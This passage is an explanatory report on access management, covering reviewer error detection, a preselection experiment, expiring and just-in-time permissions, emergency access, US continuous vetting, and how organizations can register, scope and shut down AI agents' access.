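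2. The program takes one approval and uses all the other reviewers' models to predict whether each of them would have approved it.
3. It gives each prediction a weight, which is higher if that reviewer has decided many similar cases.
4. It adds up the weights of the models that predict approval and divides by the total weight. If the result is below a chosen threshold, it flags the approval as suspicious.

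The researchers' first version had no weights, and its models predicted approval for almost everything. Most of the training decisions were approvals, and a model trained on one department's decisions predicted approval when the program applied it to another department. Some models had only one training decision.

Suppose a reviewer approves Tom's old claims access after his move to complaints, and ten other reviewers have models. Two of them have handled several similar transfers, so their models have a weight of 0.9 each, and both predict removal. The other eight have only reviewed unrelated departments. Their models have a weight of 0.1 each and predict approval. Although 80% of the models predict approval, its weighted score is only 0.8 divided by 2.6, or 0.31. This is below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers used in their final test, so the program would flag the approval.

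They ran that test on one large application, where reviewers had approved 34,744 permissions. The program flagged 33 of these approvals, and experts from the companies involved agreed that 30 were wrong.

This is a good result for a company that wants a short list of probable mistakes, which is what the researchers intended. They chose strict settings so that the experts could look at every flagged case. But the 91% is only the share of flagged approvals that were wrong. The 30 confirmed mistakes are fewer than one in 1,000 approvals, and we don't know how many mistakes the program missed, because nobody checked a sample of the approvals it didn't flag.

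The method also depends on some reviewers deciding similar cases correctly. If every manager approves the supplier export for clerks who don't need it, all the models will predict approval, and the program will flag nothing.

### A manager and an administrator

Four of the flagged approvals were for two employees who had left the company in the past month. Their manager, who knew they had left, revoked all their other permissions. A system administrator, whom nobody had told, approved these four.

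It would be unfair to call the administrator careless, because the permissions may have been reasonable for the two people's previous jobs. The company could have avoided the mistake by comparing the accounts with an up-to-date personnel list before the review. It could also have sent the administrator's decisions back for a second review after the manager had revoked all the other access.

According to the experts, other mistakes apparently happened simply because some reviewers pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly. A clearer screen might prevent some of those errors, but the administrator would have learned about the departures from it only if the company had included that information.

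### An experiment with known answers

Baumer and colleagues invented a marketing department so that they would know which permissions its staff needed. They asked 102 students, most with a background in business computing and IT security, to act as the department's head and review 160 permissions, of which the staff needed exactly half. A careful reader could work out every correct answer from a one-page description of the work of the department's graphic design, social media and event teams.

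The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups of 34. The first group saw "approve" and "remove" buttons beside each permission, with neither selected. The software had already selected "approve" for the second group and "remove" for the third. Students could change any selection.

| | No preselection | "Approve" preselected | "Remove" preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions approved | 57.8% | 58.7% | 51.8% |
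| Excess share of the permissions kept | 21.0% | 20.8% | 22.9% |
| Average time | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Excess permissions kept, out of 80 | about 20 | about 21 | about 16 |
| Needed permissions removed, out of 80 | about 8 | about 7 | about 13 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published averages. The department had 312 pairings of a person with a permission they did not need, 80 of them granted. If a group kept *x* excess permissions and *y* needed ones, its balanced accuracy is the average of *y*/80 and (312 − *x*)/312. The group without a preselection kept 92.5 permissions on average and had a balanced accuracy of 91.9%, so *x* must be about 20 and *y* about 72.

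The "remove" preselection therefore led students to remove four or five more excess permissions and about five more needed ones. Baumer and colleagues write that this group revoked fewer excess permissions than the group with no preselection, but their averages imply that it revoked more. They relied on the false discovery rate, which is the share of the permissions each student kept that were excess. That share can rise when a student removes many needed permissions, even if few excess ones remain.

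The groups showed a statistically significant difference in the number of removals (*p* = 0.039). They did not differ significantly on the measures of quality, but this is weak evidence that preselection has no effect on quality, because an experiment of this size had only a 13% chance of detecting a small effect and a 60% chance of detecting a medium one.

Both preselections saved time, and students given one reported less frustration than those who had to click a button for every permission. A company with hundreds of reviewers benefits from saving each of them a few minutes, provided they still read the list.

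Of the 102 students, 99 improved the department's access overall. Two of the other three followed the preselection throughout, and so approved everything or removed everything. The six students who finished in six minutes or less had an average balanced accuracy of 77.1%, below the 87.2% the department started with. But across all the students, spending longer was not associated with better results. A company could sensibly ask someone to recheck an extremely fast review, but it shouldn't assume that a slow one was careful.

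The students also judged their own performance fairly well. Their self-ratings correlated with their balanced accuracy at about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Baumer and colleagues suggest that companies ask reviewers to rate themselves too. This takes almost no effort, but a manager whose name is on the result may answer less frankly than a student.

### Why reviewers lean towards approval

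A student who made no mistakes would have approved 50% of the permissions. The group without a preselection approved 57.8%, keeping about 20 permissions it should have removed and removing about 8 it should have kept. This tendency to approve too much is called approval bias.

Managers have the same reason as administrators to fear blame for removing access. If they approve an excess permission instead, they share responsibility with everyone who approved it before. The person who loses access is also a colleague the manager has to work with.

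None of these pressures existed in the experiment, where the staff were imaginary and nobody could complain. Baumer and colleagues suggest that the students generally preferred to leave things as they were, which psychologists call status quo bias. This would explain why preselecting "approve" made so little difference, since the students already tended to approve, while preselecting "remove" brought the approval rate close to 50%.

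Some of the extra approvals may have been a deliberate choice rather than a bias. The instructions warned that an employee who lost a needed permission might be unable to work until a slow request went through. They also warned that excess access was a security risk, but a student who was unsure may have thought the interruption more serious.

### From students to managers

The students removed about three quarters of the excess permissions. Company managers would probably remove a smaller share, because they don't get a page with all the information they need to answer correctly. A manager who sees CLM_PAY_A2 on the list may have to find the system's owner, ask what it means, and then ask Tom whether he still uses it. The students also had only one department to learn about and no other work waiting.

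The experiment's even split between needed and excess permissions also kept the share of mistaken removals low. Without a preselection, students removed about 75% of the excess permissions and wrongly removed about 10% of the needed ones. Suppose managers removed permissions at the same rates from a list of 1,000, of which 50 were excess. They would remove about 38 excess permissions and 95 needed ones. Roughly seven out of ten removals would be mistakes, compared with about one in eight in the experiment.

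Managers who know that most access is legitimate therefore have good reason to be more cautious about removing it than the students were. They would wrongly remove less access, but they would also miss more excess access. The experiment cannot show how much more cautious managers would be, so its detection rate of about 75% shouldn't be used as an estimate for a real company.

### What a low revocation rate can show

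Reviewers at one telecommunications company revoked only 1.2% of permissions. Baumer and colleagues compare this with the 22.8% that their ten experts thought were excess in medium-sized and large organizations generally, and see a clear need for improvement. Nobody measured the share of excess permissions at the company itself, so the comparison doesn't establish that its reviewers were rubber-stamping, which means approving the list without considering it.

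The detection rate depends heavily on that missing number. If all 887 removals were correct, it would be 887 divided by the number of excess permissions on the list:

| Share of permissions that were excess | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 22.8% | 5% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 2% | 62% |
| 1.4% | 89% |

The company reviewed access every quarter. If the earlier reviews had worked well, reviewers would have found little to remove except access that had become unnecessary in the past three months. A low revocation rate can therefore result from a careful review when there is little unneeded access, or from a careless review when there is a lot.

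Repeated reviews make the two cases even harder to tell apart. Suppose 100 permissions at a company become unnecessary every quarter, and only quarterly reviews remove them. If reviewers find 90% of the unnecessary permissions each time, the total before each review levels off at about 111, and they remove 100. If they find only 5%, the total levels off at 2,000, and they again remove 100. After enough reviews, the number removed depends on how quickly permissions become unnecessary, not on how carefully reviewers check.

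This is also a problem for companies that judge a review by the number of removals. Puchta, Groll and Pernul, in *Leveraging Dynamic Information for Identity and Access Management*, describe judging reviews this way as a usual practice. They reason that better-informed reviewers will be more confident about removing access. That is plausible, but reviewers can also become confident about removing access an employee needs, so a company that rewards managers for removals could end up with more angry employees.

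A better test is to have someone who knows the work recheck a random sample of the approvals. At Tom's insurance company, reviewers confirmed 2,250 permissions and revoked 150. Suppose an expert rechecks 225 of the confirmed permissions and finds that 27, or 12%, are excess. Then about 270 of the 2,250 are probably excess. If the 150 removals were correct, the reviewers found 150 of about 420 excess permissions among those they decided on, a detection rate of 36%.

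The sample gives only an estimate, and it depends on the expert being right. But checking 225 permissions thoroughly is far less work than reviewing all 2,400 again. The company should also check a sample of the removals, since it would otherwise count mistaken removals as successes.

### How long an excess permission lasts

If reviewers miss a permission they should remove, they can catch it at the next review. The average time an unneeded permission stays in place therefore depends on how often a company holds reviews and what share of these permissions reviewers catch each time.

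Suppose reviews take place every *T* months and each removes an excess permission with probability *p*, the detection rate. A permission can become excess at any time between two reviews, so it waits *T*/2 months on average for the next one. It takes 1/*p* reviews on average to remove it. The wait for the first of these is *T*/2, and each of the remaining 1/*p* − 1 reviews adds another *T* months. The average life of an excess permission is therefore:

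*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

| Detection rate | Review every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58.5 months | 117 months | 234 months |
| 25% | 10.5 months | 21 months | 42 months |
| 50% | 4.5 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 90% | 1.8 months | 3.7 months | 7.3 months |

If quarterly reviews each find 5% of unneeded permissions, a permission lasts nearly five years after the need for it ends, compared with about seven months if a yearly review finds 90%. The yearly review also requires only a quarter as many decisions.

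Frequent reviews can still be worthwhile. Quarterly reviews would match the careful yearly one if each found about 34% of the excess, so a company whose reviews already work fairly well might gain from holding them more often. But asking managers four times a year might make them less careful, as the people Jaferian and colleagues interviewed had reason to fear. To test this, a company could randomly assign some departments to quarterly reviews and others to yearly ones, then recheck a sample of the approvals from both groups.

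The formula assumes that every excess permission has the same chance of removal at every review, regardless of what happened at earlier ones. In practice, the same manager may see the same meaningless permission name at each review and approve it every time.

This can make the average life much longer than the formula suggests. Suppose half of a company's excess permissions are easy to recognize, and reviewers find 90% of those each quarter but only 5% of the rest. The average detection rate for newly excess permissions is 47.5%, for which the formula gives 4.8 months. But the easy ones last 1.8 months on average and the hard ones 58.5, so the true average is about 30 months. If reviewers can never recognize that a permission is excess, no number of reviews will remove it, so sending it to a different person or describing it better would help more than shortening the interval.

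### Giving reviewers more help

Reviewers seem to remove more access when they have more information. According to Groll, reviewers in two real company cases revoked significantly more permissions when they could see additional data from other systems. Such data can include how often people use a permission. But revoking more permissions does not necessarily mean that reviewers made better decisions.

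The ten experts whom Baumer and colleagues interviewed also suggested grouping similar decisions, so that a manager could revoke in one step everything held by someone who had left. They wanted the access team to be approachable, because reviewers might then admit that they didn't understand something. One expert's company had required a written reason for each decision, and a reviewer got around this by typing question marks. The experiment tested only preselected answers, so these suggestions rest on the experts' experience.

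Language models could help with permissions that reviewers don't understand. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, tested models on policies for Amazon's cloud service, which are written rules that specify who may do what with which data. For each policy, the models had to classify 20 requests, half of which were allowed, as allowed or denied. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, got 59–68% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The best of them was Grok 3, released in early 2025. Newer models are much more capable, so these scores are out of date.

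The researchers then built PolicySummarizer, which calculates exactly which requests a policy allows. A language model rewrites the result in a shorter, more readable form, and the software measures how closely this version matches the exact one. If the match falls below a threshold the user sets, the software shows the exact version instead.

In a user test, the tool raised participants' accuracy on the hardest part of reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93%, and 88% of them preferred it to reading the policy's code. The size of the improvement suggests that people often approve changes to access because they can't tell what the changes do. However, a shortened description can still leave something out. Across the policies tested, the shortened descriptions had an average similarity of 0.93 to the exact versions, and the missing part could be the one that exposes customer data.

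PolicySummarizer explains what a policy allows, but not whether anyone needs that access. Tom's manager could use it to learn that a permission lets Tom approve claim payments, but would still have to find out whether Tom is helping his old team. Kern's dissertation, completed in December 2025, suggests using language models to find errors in access data or to give reviewers a better overview. Kern knew of no research that had tried this.

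A model that recommended "approve" or "remove" for each permission would work much like the preselected answers in the students' experiment. Baumer and colleagues estimated how much the quality of such advice matters by regrouping the students' decisions. Balanced accuracy was 93.1% when they combined only the decisions where the preselection had been correct, and 88.5% when they combined only those where it had been wrong. Students sometimes followed bad advice and ignored good advice, so even with perfect recommendations, 17.8% of the permissions they kept were excess.

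Managers might follow a model more readily than a button that was the same for every permission, especially if the model had been right many times. Several of the experts feared that reviewers would trust the software and accept whatever it had selected, and some doubted that an auditor would count that as a decision.

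## Replacing permanent access with access that expires

In an access review, a permission usually stays unless a reviewer decides to remove it. An organization can reverse this default by putting an end date on every grant, by giving administrators access for only a few hours when they request it, or by automatically removing permissions that people have stopped using. Access can then end without anyone having to notice that it is unnecessary.

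### What happens when nobody acts

Suppose Tom's manager never answers a message about one of Tom's old claims permissions. Tom would keep the access under a review that keeps permissions when managers don't reply, but he would lose it if the permission had an end date.

Another advantage of the new default is that the person who wants to keep a permission has to ask for it. That person has a reason to make the request and usually knows whether they still use the permission.

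Mistakes are also easier to notice when access expires, because people complain when they lack access they need but not when they have too much. The organization therefore needs a quick way to restore access.

### An end date on every grant

On the request form, the requester states what the permission is for and when the work should finish. The approver can agree, refuse or choose an earlier date. The system reminds the holder shortly before the end date, then removes the permission unless someone has approved a new request. The requests leave a record of who wanted the access, why, who approved it and for how long. If one of Tom's permissions later looks odd, his new manager can see that it was for a project that ended in May.

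Some access can follow a schedule, so nobody has to request it each time. ramimac.me's *Just-in-Time Cloud Access* (2023) quotes a Google book that suggests tying temporary access to on-call rotations, in which engineers take turns dealing with urgent problems. Each engineer has access only during their turn.

Setting an end date is harder for permanent duties, because any date is arbitrary. If the company chooses a year, managers will receive lists of expiring permissions and may renew them out of habit. If they renew 95% of the unneeded ones each time, an unneeded permission lasts 234 months on average, the same as under a yearly review that finds 5% of them. The end date helps only if renewing takes some thought. The company could require employees to request each renewal separately and give a current reason.

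### Administrator access for a few hours

Segment, which makes software for handling customer data, built a system for temporary access to its cloud accounts. Li explains in *Access Service* that one engineering manager used to handle every request, and that the access he granted lasted until the employee left.

Under the new process, an engineer who needs access to a system requests one role, gives a reason, chooses a duration and selects one or more approvers from a list of people who work closely with that system. Nobody can approve their own request, not even the system's owner. An approver can refuse if the duration seems too long, or tell the engineer to ask for read-only access instead. The software grants the role as soon as someone approves it and sends a reminder before it expires.

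Engineers at Segment can ask for access for a day, a week, two weeks or four weeks. For roles they use in their daily work, they can choose access that renews itself each time they use it. More sensitive roles don't have this option and need a new approval each time. A program checks for expired grants once a day, so a one-day grant can last almost two days.

To see how much the choice of method matters, suppose Grace, a database administrator at Tom's insurance company, needs permission to change the claims database for two hours a month. That is 24 of the 8,760 hours in a year.

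| Arrangement | Hours a year Grace has the permission | How long it lasts after she stops needing it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing access | 8,760 | Until someone removes it |
| End date every 12 months | 8,760 | Up to 12 months |
| Removal after 90 days without use | 8,760 | Up to 90 days |
| One-week grant each month | 2,016 | Up to a week |
| One-day grant each month | 288 | Up to a day |
| Two-hour grant each month | 24 | Up to two hours |

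The yearly end date and the 90-day rule only limit how long Grace's permission lasts after she stops doing the work. Two-hour grants also reduce her exposure while she is still doing it. If each request takes five minutes of Grace's time and five of an approver's, the requests take up two hours of staff time a year.

Two-hour grants remove 99.7% of the hours in which a thief with Grace's password could change the database, but they probably reduce the risk by less than that. The thief could wait until she next has access, or send a request in her name and hope that the approver doesn't check with her. Two hours is also long enough to do a lot of damage. Muneeb Akhter deleted about 96 databases in less than an hour.

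### Removal after a period without use

An organization can also give people ordinary permissions at first and later remove the ones they don't use. This requires no end dates, and people need to request access only if something goes wrong.

Netflix does this for its software. According to tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, each new application gets a standard set of permissions. A program called Repokid monitors what the application does, removes the permissions it doesn't use, and restores them if it detects a failure. Applications that everyone has forgotten end up with no permissions.

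Removals don't need anyone's approval, but a delay can give people time to object. *Repokid*'s documentation describes an option to schedule removals, with a default delay of seven days. The program also saves each earlier set of permissions, so an administrator can restore one with a single command. It tracks how many permissions each application has over time.

The main danger is removing a permission that someone needs only once a year. Suppose Owen prepares the year-end supplier report every January, and the company removes permissions after 90 days without use. He loses access to the supplier data in April. A week's notice won't help much, because he has no reason to think about the report then, and nothing fails until the following January. Automatic restoration works best when a failure soon follows the removal. By January, the administrator may not realize that the removal caused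 the failure.

Removing disaster-recovery permissions is even riskier, because the organization may not discover that they are missing until a disaster happens. Token Security (2026), a security vendor, advises checking job schedules and recovery needs before removing anything, and trying each removal on a small scale first. That is sensible, but it brings back some of the manual work that automation was supposed to save. For human users, it may be easier to let rarely used permissions expire and make them quick to request again.

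Besides removing unused permissions, software can write a new set based on what someone has done recently. Amazon's cloud service offers this, but *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) warns that the new set may be too strict and need loosening by hand.

### What companies have measured

Segment's result is the most useful. Before the switch to expiring access, the company compared the privileged roles its employees held with those they had used in the previous 30 days, and found that 60% of the access was unused. After the switch, nobody had permanent access to a privileged cloud role, and the number of people with privileged access at any one time had fallen by 90%.

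The reduction was larger than 60% because the new system also removed access that people did use. For example, an engineer who needed a role for one day in a month might hold it only for that day. Li reports that more people had used the administrator roles in the past 30 days than held them when the company counted.

This is good evidence that a company can remove most of its standing administrator access and keep working. However, Li gives no figures for how often engineers requested the same role again, how many requests approvers refused, or how often expired access interrupted someone's work. Some engineers may also have stopped doing useful tasks because asking for access was a nuisance.

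Temporal, another software company, introduced access on request in early 2023. Sherman (2023), in *Rolling out access hours at Temporal*, estimates that this cut the hours of access to 12.5% of the previous total. Sherman reached this figure by assuming, not measuring, that half the engineers need half the accounts for half of each day. The real figure could be much lower, since Sherman describes these needs as infrequent, but confirming that would require checking the access logs.

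ramimac.me lists more than 20 companies that have described their systems for temporary access since 2015. These accounts probably make such systems look more successful than they are, because a company that tried one and gave up has little reason to write about it.

Vendors often quote more dramatic numbers. Token Security cites a Microsoft finding that cloud identities use only about 1% of their permissions and that more than 60% of these identities are completely inactive. An organization couldn't necessarily remove the other 99% of permissions safely, because people and systems may need permissions they haven't used. If the 1% is an average across all identities, the inactive ones lower it, and closing them would be much simpler than making every permission expire.

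### Approval without thought

Access that expires can require many more decisions than periodic reviews. The insurer's claims payment system has 400 high-risk permissions. Reviewing them quarterly takes 1,600 decisions a year, but if each holder requests access once a month, approvers have to make 4,800. They may start approving everything, as tired reviewers do.

Li imagines a request from Kyle, who wants an administrator role to "debug". The approver doesn't know who Kyle is or whether read-only access would be enough, but has other work to do and approves it. Segment responded to this problem by dividing requests among people who know each system. They can judge the requests better, though they may find it awkward to refuse a close colleague.

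A company can also approve requests for less sensitive access automatically. According to its *Cloud Access Control Policy*, the software company Sourcegraph plans to give staff no access to customers' systems by default and to approve requests for ordinary user access automatically. Automatic approval won't stop a bad request, but the access still expires and leaves a record. It is also less misleading than having a manager who approves everything, because nobody will mistake it for a check.

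If engineers currently have full administrator access, Sherman recommends first letting them request it for the whole working day without approval, then using the records to decide where to be stricter. If a company begins with compulsory approvals and grants that last only minutes, its engineers are likely to revolt.

### Emergency access

Some access is needed too urgently to wait for a colleague's approval. Sinclair and Smith heard of an oil refinery that protected its control room with a password but wrote it on the door, since anyone might have to turn things off in a fire. A power company let anyone in its control room do anything, because checking permissions during an emergency would take too long.

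"Break-glass" access, named after the glass cover on a fire alarm, lets an employee who needs more access take it immediately, after acknowledging that this is a serious step and that someone will check it later. The system should alert the security team at once, record what the employee does and end the access after a few hours. If the emergency lasts longer, the employee can extend the access by giving a new reason.

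Automatic expiry is important for emergency access because people forget to revoke it. An engineer who fixes a payment system at 4 a.m. goes to bed, and the next morning everyone is busy investigating the failure. If the engineer used a shared emergency password, someone also has to change it. If employees use emergency access every week, the company should ask whether their normal permissions are too narrow.

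In *The Data Enclave Advantage*, Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025) propose that emergency accounts have no permanent permissions. Staff would use these accounts only to request temporary access, which several people would have to approve. The paper promotes an approach from a company where two of the three work, and it reports no trial of it. It cites a breach at Microsoft as a warning about permanent emergency access, but by its own description the attacker got in through an old test account.

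Requiring several approvers would make misuse harder, but it could leave a hospital or power company waiting during a crisis. The request system might have failed too. Segment has a separate emergency route with different approval rules so that an on-call engineer isn't stuck in the middle of the night. Google lets its staff reach customers' data directly during an outage if necessary. According to Google Cloud, the tools log the access and the engineer's justification, and a security team audits the access.

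### Letting staff exceed their permissions

Zhao and Johnson (2010), in *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives*, proposed extending this idea from emergencies to everyday work. Each employee would have a basic level of access and could go beyond it without asking. The company would audit these decisions afterwards and penalize misuse. Their proposal came from the month that Eric Johnson, the Dartmouth professor whose estimates of excess access appear earlier, spent studying a large investment bank.

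The penalty for misusing extra access has to be large enough to outweigh the chance of getting away with it. Suppose an employee could gain $1,000 by misusing a customer's data, and the company audits one in 20 uses of extra access. If an audit always detects misuse, the penalty must be equivalent to losing more than $20,000 for the employee's expected loss to exceed the gain. If the company audits one in five, the threshold falls to $5,000.

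Zhao and Johnson used game theory, the mathematics of how people respond to one another's incentives, to show that such a policy can control both excess and missing access. They did not test the policy in a field trial, and their result depends on employees weighing penalties as the model assumes. Real auditors would also make mistakes. If they sometimes punish people who had a good reason, honest employees may decide that helping a customer quickly isn't worth the risk.

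Penalties also do little to deter a thief using someone else's password or an employee the company has just fired, and an audit can't make a stolen file secret again. The Tuck School of Business's *A Longer Leash* reports that the researchers advise against the scheme for the most sensitive information. The scheme seems better suited to data that many employees might legitimately need, where a single misuse would do limited harm and the company could detect it from the logs.

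### From periodic reinvestigation to continuous vetting

The US government has been making a related change in how it checks whether staff can be trusted to keep their jobs and their access to secrets. It used to reinvestigate people with a secret clearance every ten years and those with a top-secret clearance every five, according to Joint Base San Antonio. Under continuous vetting, computers keep checking public and government records, and an alert about someone can prompt an investigation, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. Some alerts come from Rap Back, an FBI service that reports new arrests. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most of the vetting, says it scheduled contractors' staff to start joining Rap Back in April 2026.

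The main benefit of continuous vetting is that it finds problems sooner. DCSA estimates that it identifies them three years earlier for high-risk positions and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones, according to an earlier edition of the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform. These estimates look high, because a problem that arises at a random time would go undetected for half a cycle on average, which is two and a half years with a five-year cycle and five years with a ten-year one. Late or careless reinvestigations could account for the difference.

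Each quarter, the system produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 people enrolled, and someone has to investigate them. Pending follow-up cases rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

Unresolved alerts can also hold up people who have done nothing wrong. In September, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH told a government advisory committee that these alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them. It rated about 460,000 (92%) as low-risk and about 10,000 (2%) as high-risk.

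DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. Requests had already fallen from 7,716 in the first quarter of 2025 to 73 in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). But agencies had enrolled only 78% of the whole workforce in continuous vetting, and only 54% of staff in "public trust" positions, where misconduct could damage confidence in the government but not national security. OPM's *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan* had set a deadline of September 30, 2025 for enrolling all public trust staff. The council rates its progress on managing risk as "poor" and aims to enroll everyone by September 2028.

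If a company replacing access reviews with automatic expiry cancels the reviews before every system supports end dates, some people may for a while have access that is neither reviewed nor set to expire.

Continuous vetting doesn't reverse the default, however, because a person stays cleared unless an alert arrives. It also checks whether people can still be trusted rather than whether they still need their access, so Ruth could pass every check and keep her permission to edit suppliers' bank details.

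Contractor employees with security clearances must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level, according to DCSA's *Industry Continuous Vetting Guidance* (2026). For someone with a secret clearance, that is twice as often as the old reinvestigation. The questionnaire can reveal things that may not appear in any database, such as a close friendship with a foreign official.

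## Giving AI agents an owner, a defined task and an end date

An organization can manage an AI agent's access much as it manages staff access. It registers the agent when someone sets it up, changes its permissions when its task changes, and removes them when the work ends. But the personnel department keeps no record of agents, so a particular person has to know what each one is for and when it should stop.

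### From registration to shutdown

Suppose an insurance company sets up an agent that reads incoming claims, looks up each customer's policy and drafts a reply. Leila, who runs the claims department, takes responsibility for it. The company records the agent's purpose, Leila's name, the 12 permissions it needs and an end date six months away.

| For an employee | For an AI agent | What the organization should do |
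|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Registration | Name an owner, a task, the permissions and an end date |
| Transfer | New task or tool | Add what the new work needs and remove what only the old work needed |
| Departure | Shutdown | Stop the program and remove all its access |
| Manager's departure | Owner's departure | Find a new owner or shut the agent down |

In March, Leila wants the agent to book repair visits instead of drafting replies. The agent needs four new permissions for this and no longer needs five of its old ones, so it should end up with 11. If the developer only adds permissions, it will have 16. The same mistake happens in a badly handled transfer, but it is easier to miss here because a developer can add a tool in a few minutes without telling anyone.

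Shutting down an agent takes one more step than removing a departing employee's access, because the agent may keep running every night until someone stops the program. IT should stop the program, disable the agent's account, end its sessions, and replace any passwords or keys it could read.

Registering an AI agent is of little use if the registration can't be traced to a person. Many agents connect to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP has relied on a method that lets any program register itself and receive credentials, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. The tool's operator then has a list of registered programs but may not know who is responsible for any of them.

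### An agent's own account or a user's

An agent can have its own account or act through the account of the person it works for.

If the claims agent has its own account, an administrator can disable that account without interrupting anyone else's work, and the logs record the agent's actions under its own name. However, the account stays open when the people who use the agent change jobs or leave, so somebody has to remember to close it.

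Suppose Tom has an assistant that logs in as him to help with complaints. It can use all 35 of his permissions, although it needs only six. When Tom leaves and IT removes his access, the assistant loses access too, which is an advantage. But if the company wants to stop only the assistant, it has to find and cancel the tokens the assistant uses, because disabling the account would also lock Tom out.

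Borrowed logins also make the logs less useful. South warns that systems often record an agent's action exactly as if the user had done it. If a complaint is wrongly closed, the company may be unable to tell whether Tom or the assistant closed it.

South recommends replacing borrowed logins with delegated access. Tom would pass on only the six permissions the assistant needs, and its token would name both Tom and the assistant. A common token format already has a field for this. The log could then show that the assistant closed the complaint on Tom's authority.

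| | Own account | Tom's login | Delegated access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions the agent can use | Those on its account | All 35 of Tom's | The six Tom passes on |
| Name in the log | The agent | Tom | Both |
| Effect of closing Tom's account | None | The agent loses access | The agent should lose access |
| How to stop only the agent | Disable its account | Find and cancel its tokens | Cancel the delegation |

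Delegation works less well for an agent that serves a whole team. Suppose 50 employees can ask the claims agent questions, but only 20 of them are allowed to read medical reports. If the agent can read the reports and doesn't check who is asking, the other 30 can learn their contents from its answers.

South advises keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will see its output. For a team of 50, this could mean giving the agent only the permissions everyone shares, which might make it useless for claims involving injuries. The alternative is to check each user's permissions before each answer, but South found no popular protocol that supports agents shared by people with different access.

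### Guidance still in draft

NIST has proposed a project on agents' identities and permissions but has not yet issued guidance from it. The proposal, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), is a draft concept paper that is mostly questions for the public.

A company can give an agent one fixed identity or a new identity for each task. A fixed identity gives the company a single history to examine. New identities stop permissions building up across tasks, but an agent that does 200 tasks a day would need 200 of them, and the company would need a reliable way to link them all to the same agent and owner.

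Booth and colleagues also ask how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. They add that an agent might combine data from several sources into an answer that is more sensitive than any one of them.

The project would initially cover agents inside organizations and leave out those from untrusted outside sources. NIST plans to build an example system from commercial products and publish a guide to it, as it did for the simulated bank. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November 10 conference session on NIST's next steps.

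In the OpenID Foundation's paper, South considers existing login standards adequate when an agent uses several tools within one organization while the user waits for the result. They are less suitable when the agent works unattended for hours, crosses into another organization's systems or hands work to other agents.

South suggests registering and shutting down agents through SCIM, a standard that many organizations use to create, change and remove staff accounts across their systems. An experimental extension would add a type of account for agents, with a field for their owners. When an organization deleted an agent's record, every connected system would delete the agent's account too. South argues that this is necessary because canceling an agent's current credentials leaves its identity in place. The extension was still a draft in October 2025.

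### Microsoft's Entra Agent ID

Companies can give agents owners and end dates before these standards are ready. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID creates accounts for AI agents in Entra, Microsoft's system for managing logins and access. It became generally available in April 2026, according to Devicebase's *General Availability* (2026).

Each agent must have at least one sponsor from the start, according to Microsoft. The sponsor is someone like Leila, who understands what the agent is for and decides whether the department still needs it. Microsoft uses "owner" for a technical administrator who manages the agent's settings and credentials, and an agent can exist without one.

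If nobody names a sponsor, the person who creates the agent usually becomes its sponsor. This puts a name on the record, but it may be the wrong one. A developer who builds 30 agents for other departments could become the sponsor of all 30 without hearing when a department stops using one. A company can also make a group the sponsor, but then each member may assume that someone else is keeping track.

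Agents can receive permissions in bundles with an end date. Either a sponsor or the agent's own software can request a bundle, and the request goes to approvers the company has chosen. Microsoft says the sponsor gets a reminder as the end date approaches and can ask for an extension, which may need fresh approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the access ends, which is the safer default described in the previous section.

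When a sponsor leaves the organization, Entra makes their manager the new sponsor. If two of a manager's staff leave and each sponsored five agents, she becomes responsible for ten agents she didn't set up and may never have used. The company could ask her to confirm each one within 30 days and disable any she doesn't confirm. It should do the same when a sponsor moves to another department, because they may no longer know what the agent does.

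A sponsor can disable an agent, but only an owner or administrator can turn it back on, according to Entradiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. Making an agent easier to stop than to restart is sensible in an emergency, but an unsure sponsor may hesitate to take a step they can't undo.

Administrators also have to disable the right account. Some agents have both their own identity and a user account, which may include a mailbox. Rencore's documentation warns that an agent is "half-decommissioned" if an administrator disables only the user account, because the agent can still use the permissions attached to its identity.

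According to Entradiff, Entra access policies that target an agent's identity don't apply when the agent acts on behalf of a user, because Entra checks the user instead. If the insurer blocked only the claims agent's identity from the payroll system, the agent might still reach payroll when acting for a user who has access.

Periodic reviews are less developed than expiry. Microsoft's *Manage agents* lists access reviews among the product's controls. In May, Microsoft (2026) staff said that organizations could require sponsors or owners to review their agents periodically, but said of these reviews, "Today, they're handled manually". Entradiff has since recorded a preview (an early version for customers to try) of policies that require periodic reconfirmation.

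Another preview policy notifies the owners of an inactive agent after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455, which leaves a year between disabling and deletion to discover that someone still needed it. The policy should catch abandoned trials, but it won't catch an agent that still produces a nightly report nobody reads, because that agent is active. It also tracks use of the agent as a whole, so an agent that uses two of its 16 permissions every day could keep the other 14.

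| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
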